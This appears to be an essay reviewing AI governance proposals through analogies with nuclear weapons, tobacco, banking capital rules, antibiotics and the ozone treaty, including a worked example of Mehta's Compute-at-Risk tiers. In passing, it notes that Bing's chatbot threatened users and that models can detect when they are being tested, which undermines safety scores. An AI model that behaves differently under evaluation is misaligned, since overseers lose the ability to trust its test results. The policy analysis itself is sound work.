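*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics object that the two technologies are too different because private companies build most AI, it has countless uses, and software is much harder to track than uranium. Hatz accepts this but points out that many authors use the comparison in ways that don't require a close match. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between AI powers. Some look for plans that failed, and others cite bold proposals from the past to argue that equally bold ones deserve consideration now.

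In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead. One work in the review concludes that rivals will see any AI treaty that locks in one country's advantage as unfair. Another cites the plan as evidence that great powers can at least discuss giving up control of a technology.

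Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so authors who studied the nuclear case and found nothing useful had little chance of appearing in the review. Some of the included authors also admit that no one can rerun history to see what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently, and that a single case is a very small sample.

A single case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Its lesson applies to AI only if the same cause is present. Investors fled money market funds in 2020 because they could leave before a withdrawal limit took effect. That warning applies to AI because a developer could likewise release a model before a restriction took effect. The European Central Bank's 2012 pledge stopped a panic because the panic depended on what investors expected. An AI model's abilities don't depend on expectations, so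 the pledge's success isn't evidence that a similar approach would work for AI.

### How much evidence to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the paper compares his words with a very similar 2024 letter about AI. It also argues that existing evidence is biased towards harms that have happened before and are easy to measure. Evidence is also limited by what companies disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

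*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes the tobacco and oil cases in more detail. A 1954 study found that smokers had a death rate 52% higher than non-smokers, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The first compulsory warning, a single sentence on the packet, came in 1966. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. But the report warns against assuming that AI companies have the same motives, since many have called for transparency and published safety thresholds.

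Tobacco and fossil fuel companies hid or disputed existing evidence of harm, whereas much of the evidence about AI does not exist yet. The comparison therefore supports opening AI companies' records to outsiders more than banning their products. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels also proved real, which is not true of every suspected threat. In 1976, a supporter of mass vaccination against swine flu could have accused sceptics of delay in much the same words, but the sceptics would have been right, because the feared epidemic never came.

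Casper and colleagues recommend a milder policy than their examples suggest. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels concerns process. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. The history of antibiotics supports their argument. Britain allowed medicated feed in 1953 without laboratories that could monitor the results. Denmark's testing programme later showed which bans worked.

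The argument for waiting is also serious. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, saying that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants new rules only once researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. That standard would stop governments from restricting a model for giving advice that anyone can find with a search engine. It also fits the economic case for waiting, since a badly designed rule can last for years.

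California's experience after the veto is a small test of waiting for better evidence. Within eight months, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. The state passed SB 53 in September 2025. Waiting brought better evidence, and no known catastrophe happened in the meantime. But the evidence came from companies that chose to publish it, and by early 2026 Anthropic considered its own biology tests too ambiguous to settle the question.

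Kolt and colleagues argue that the harms of delay can multiply, while the burdens of early action only add up. They would let regulators tighten standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They would also focus most on systems with many connections to others, because a failure in one of these has more ways to spread.

The argument for acting early works well for extra safeguards and less well for a complete halt. If AI's benefits grew as fast as METR's time horizons, about tenfold a year, a one-year halt would leave them at a tenth of the level they would otherwise have reached on every later date until growth slowed. The loss from acting early would then be much more than additive.

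Societies can build resilience without settling the dispute, because it needs neither an accurate forecast nor a well-placed trigger. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider it the most neglected defence. Permanent bank buffers and South Korea's fast approval of new tests both helped in a pandemic that nobody had predicted. But extra capacity helps only for a limited time when harm grows exponentially. If harm doubled every 3.6 months, doubling society's capacity to absorb it would delay the point where harm exceeds that capacity by only 3.6 months. Measures that slow the growth of harm, such as repairing software flaws before criminals find them, can achieve more.

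### Bank capital rules adapted to AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) addresses dangers that build up in several companies at once, as mortgage losses did in banks before 2007. A technique that defeats one model's safeguards may work on similar models at other companies before any developer finishes its own review. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports from all developers and pass them to expert groups with prepared responses. Safeguards would tighten as risk grew, on the model of Basel III. The scheme would also apply to models that developers use internally, which most current rules cover only partly or not at all.

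Three metrics would determine how strict the safeguards are. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R.

C is training compute, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

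In Mehta's example, about 400 researchers inside one company use a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write code that other systems use. The central estimate of its Compute-at-Risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the top of each range and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵ and requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing.

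| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | – | – | 588 |

The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing code for other systems until an audit is complete, give it no new users or tools, and arrange independent tests. The company's own team would have to work almost 1,400 more hours to make up the missing 412 weighted hours. A government institute with full access would need only 412, which would give the company a reason to let outsiders test the model.

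Compute and hours are the only inputs that are easy to count. The weights are guesses, which Mehta calls illustrative, and the result depends on them. Raising the independence weight of the company's team from 0.3 to 0.65 would bring the total to 1,008 hours, and the model would pass. Robustness is also hard to measure, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

Another problem is that autonomy is measured against the industry's leader. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the example model's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its Compute-at-Risk would halve. The model would then leave the strictest tier even though it had not changed.

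Mehta proposes an industry-wide Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast total Compute-at-Risk is changing at the most important developers, along with results on dangerous-capability tests and standard tests of AI agents. It plays a role similar to the credit gap's in setting the countercyclical buffer. If the index measures percentage growth, steady exponential growth would never register as a surge, even at tenfold a year. If it measures absolute growth, it would rise almost continuously and the safeguards would never relax.

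The scheme is also less automatic than Mehta suggests in the summary, where faster scaling "automatically triggers stronger safeguards". A model that crosses a preset danger threshold would face tighter controls at once, but the surge index only obliges the coordinating agency to explain its decision in public. Bank regulators had the same discretion and seldom used it before COVID-19. Their later move to a permanent buffer suggests that AI developers should meet a high minimum standard at all times, with any surge index as an addition.

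Mehta anticipates the objection that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" that could give false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises first. The most promising idea, which doesn't require precise estimates, is to give a company a worse score if it discloses less. The company can then no longer gain from the regulator's ignorance, as the makers of animal antibiotics did for decades in the United States.

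### Preparing for a crisis

Mehta's scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding international cooperation may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China each put national advantage first, and AI companies far outspend their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish for a crisis and call their approach "second-best". They want governments to draft treaties now and give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also want domestic emergency powers, activated by preset triggers and supervised by courts.

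Their own case studies give limited support to the claim about crises. The 2008 financial crisis produced lasting international rules. In 2017, the malicious software WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The attack led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but produced "minimal international governance". They judge that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture".

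Even the response to the 2008 financial crisis, which they treat as a success, produced Basel III, a standard that each country decides how to apply, rather than a binding treaty. The International Health Regulations, amended after COVID-19, do bind most countries, so the response they treat as a failure produced more international law. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, which they mention only briefly, is a better example of a crisis leading to binding law. Governments adopted two conventions within five months, although these required countries to report accidents and help one another, not to run safer reactors.

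Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success of the response to the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions: all major economies suffered, the cause was clear, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered.

The argument for preparation is much stronger. American officials had a draft plan for supporting banks five months before Lehman failed, while Britain had no plan for a lockdown in 2020. A crisis can also push a government to act on a different problem, as the infant deaths in Middlesbrough and the outbreak of Legionnaires' disease did. A government that already has a careful draft is less likely to pass a hasty law then, and little is lost if nobody needs the draft.

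Emergency powers need more caution. Mehta warns that developers who expect stricter rules after a milestone may race to reach it first or hide their progress. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor substitute for acting beforehand. If countries needed a year to agree on a treaty after the first disaster, models would be far more capable by the time they signed.

### A treaty on the ozone model

Wilkinson and colleagues take their main example of a ready-made treaty from the Montreal Protocol. American officials had a draft on hydrofluorocarbons ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example supports drafting early, but no sudden disaster preceded the amendment. The original treaty does not fit the theory well either, since governments signed it before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole.

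An AI treaty on this model would start with modest limits and let members tighten them quickly as experts reported new evidence. It would need a measurable quantity to limit, like the tonnes of CFCs in the ozone treaty. Advanced chips are the most likely candidate because few companies make them, and several works in Hatz's review treat them as the AI equivalent of uranium. But inspectors would find chips harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and controlling chips helps less once somebody has released a powerful model's weights. Developers also keep getting more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a limit on compute would have to fall every year just to hold capabilities steady. The treaty would therefore need a quick procedure for tightening it.

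Countries have weaker incentives to cooperate on AI than they had to cooperate on ozone in 1987. The ozone treaty's estimated benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs, and companies could develop substitutes for CFCs. No harmless substitute can do everything a general-purpose AI model does, and a country that stopped alone would lose the benefits while remaining exposed to other countries' models. Trade restrictions on non-members helped bring countries into the ozone treaty, but they would work poorly against a bloc that could make its own chips and models.

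### Which difficulties are new

Restricting antibiotics, like restricting AI, can mean giving up large benefits, and many people already die for lack of antibiotics. Sweden, and later the rest of the EU, banned their least valuable use, growth promotion in livestock, and kept the medical ones. This approach can fail if people misstate why they want the drugs. In Britain after the Swann report, farmers got the same drugs from vets for a different stated purpose. A rule that lets a model help vaccine researchers but not weapon makers has a similar weakness, because users can lie about what they are doing.

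Restraint by one developer or country can also give a rival the lead. American CFC producers faced this problem after the 1978 spray-can ban and came to prefer a global limit. Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI because the advantage at stake was military. Hatz cites the argument that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI. They may find it easier to agree on something narrow, such as warning each other of serious incidents.

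The ozone case is a poor guide to using AI capability as a warning sign, because CFC output was closely tied to eventual damage and capability is only loosely tied to harm. Bank credit is a closer comparison, because most of the lending booms that Borio and Lowe's indicator flagged did not end in a crisis. The WHO's 2009 pandemic trigger was also a weak guide to harm, because it ignored severity. Signals like these should trigger a modest response, such as closer inspection.

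Banks have also manipulated the figures that regulators rely on, by choosing assumptions that made their assets look safe. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. China's reports of CFC production were wrong too, and scientists discovered the error by measuring the air. AI adds a difficulty absent from those cases, because models can often detect that they are being tested. The nearest equivalent to measuring the air would be for outsiders to monitor what models do in ordinary use.

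A central bank can end a bank run by lending freely, but Mehta points out that no institution could stop a dangerous AI system once it had spread. Epidemics and ozone depletion share this difficulty, since nobody can recall a virus or remove the CFCs already in the air. A developer can shut down its own servers but not stolen copies of its model. Officials who cannot count on a rescue should tolerate less danger. Under the trigger formula, halving the highest tolerable level means acting one doubling time earlier, or about 3.6 months at the recent growth rate of time horizons.
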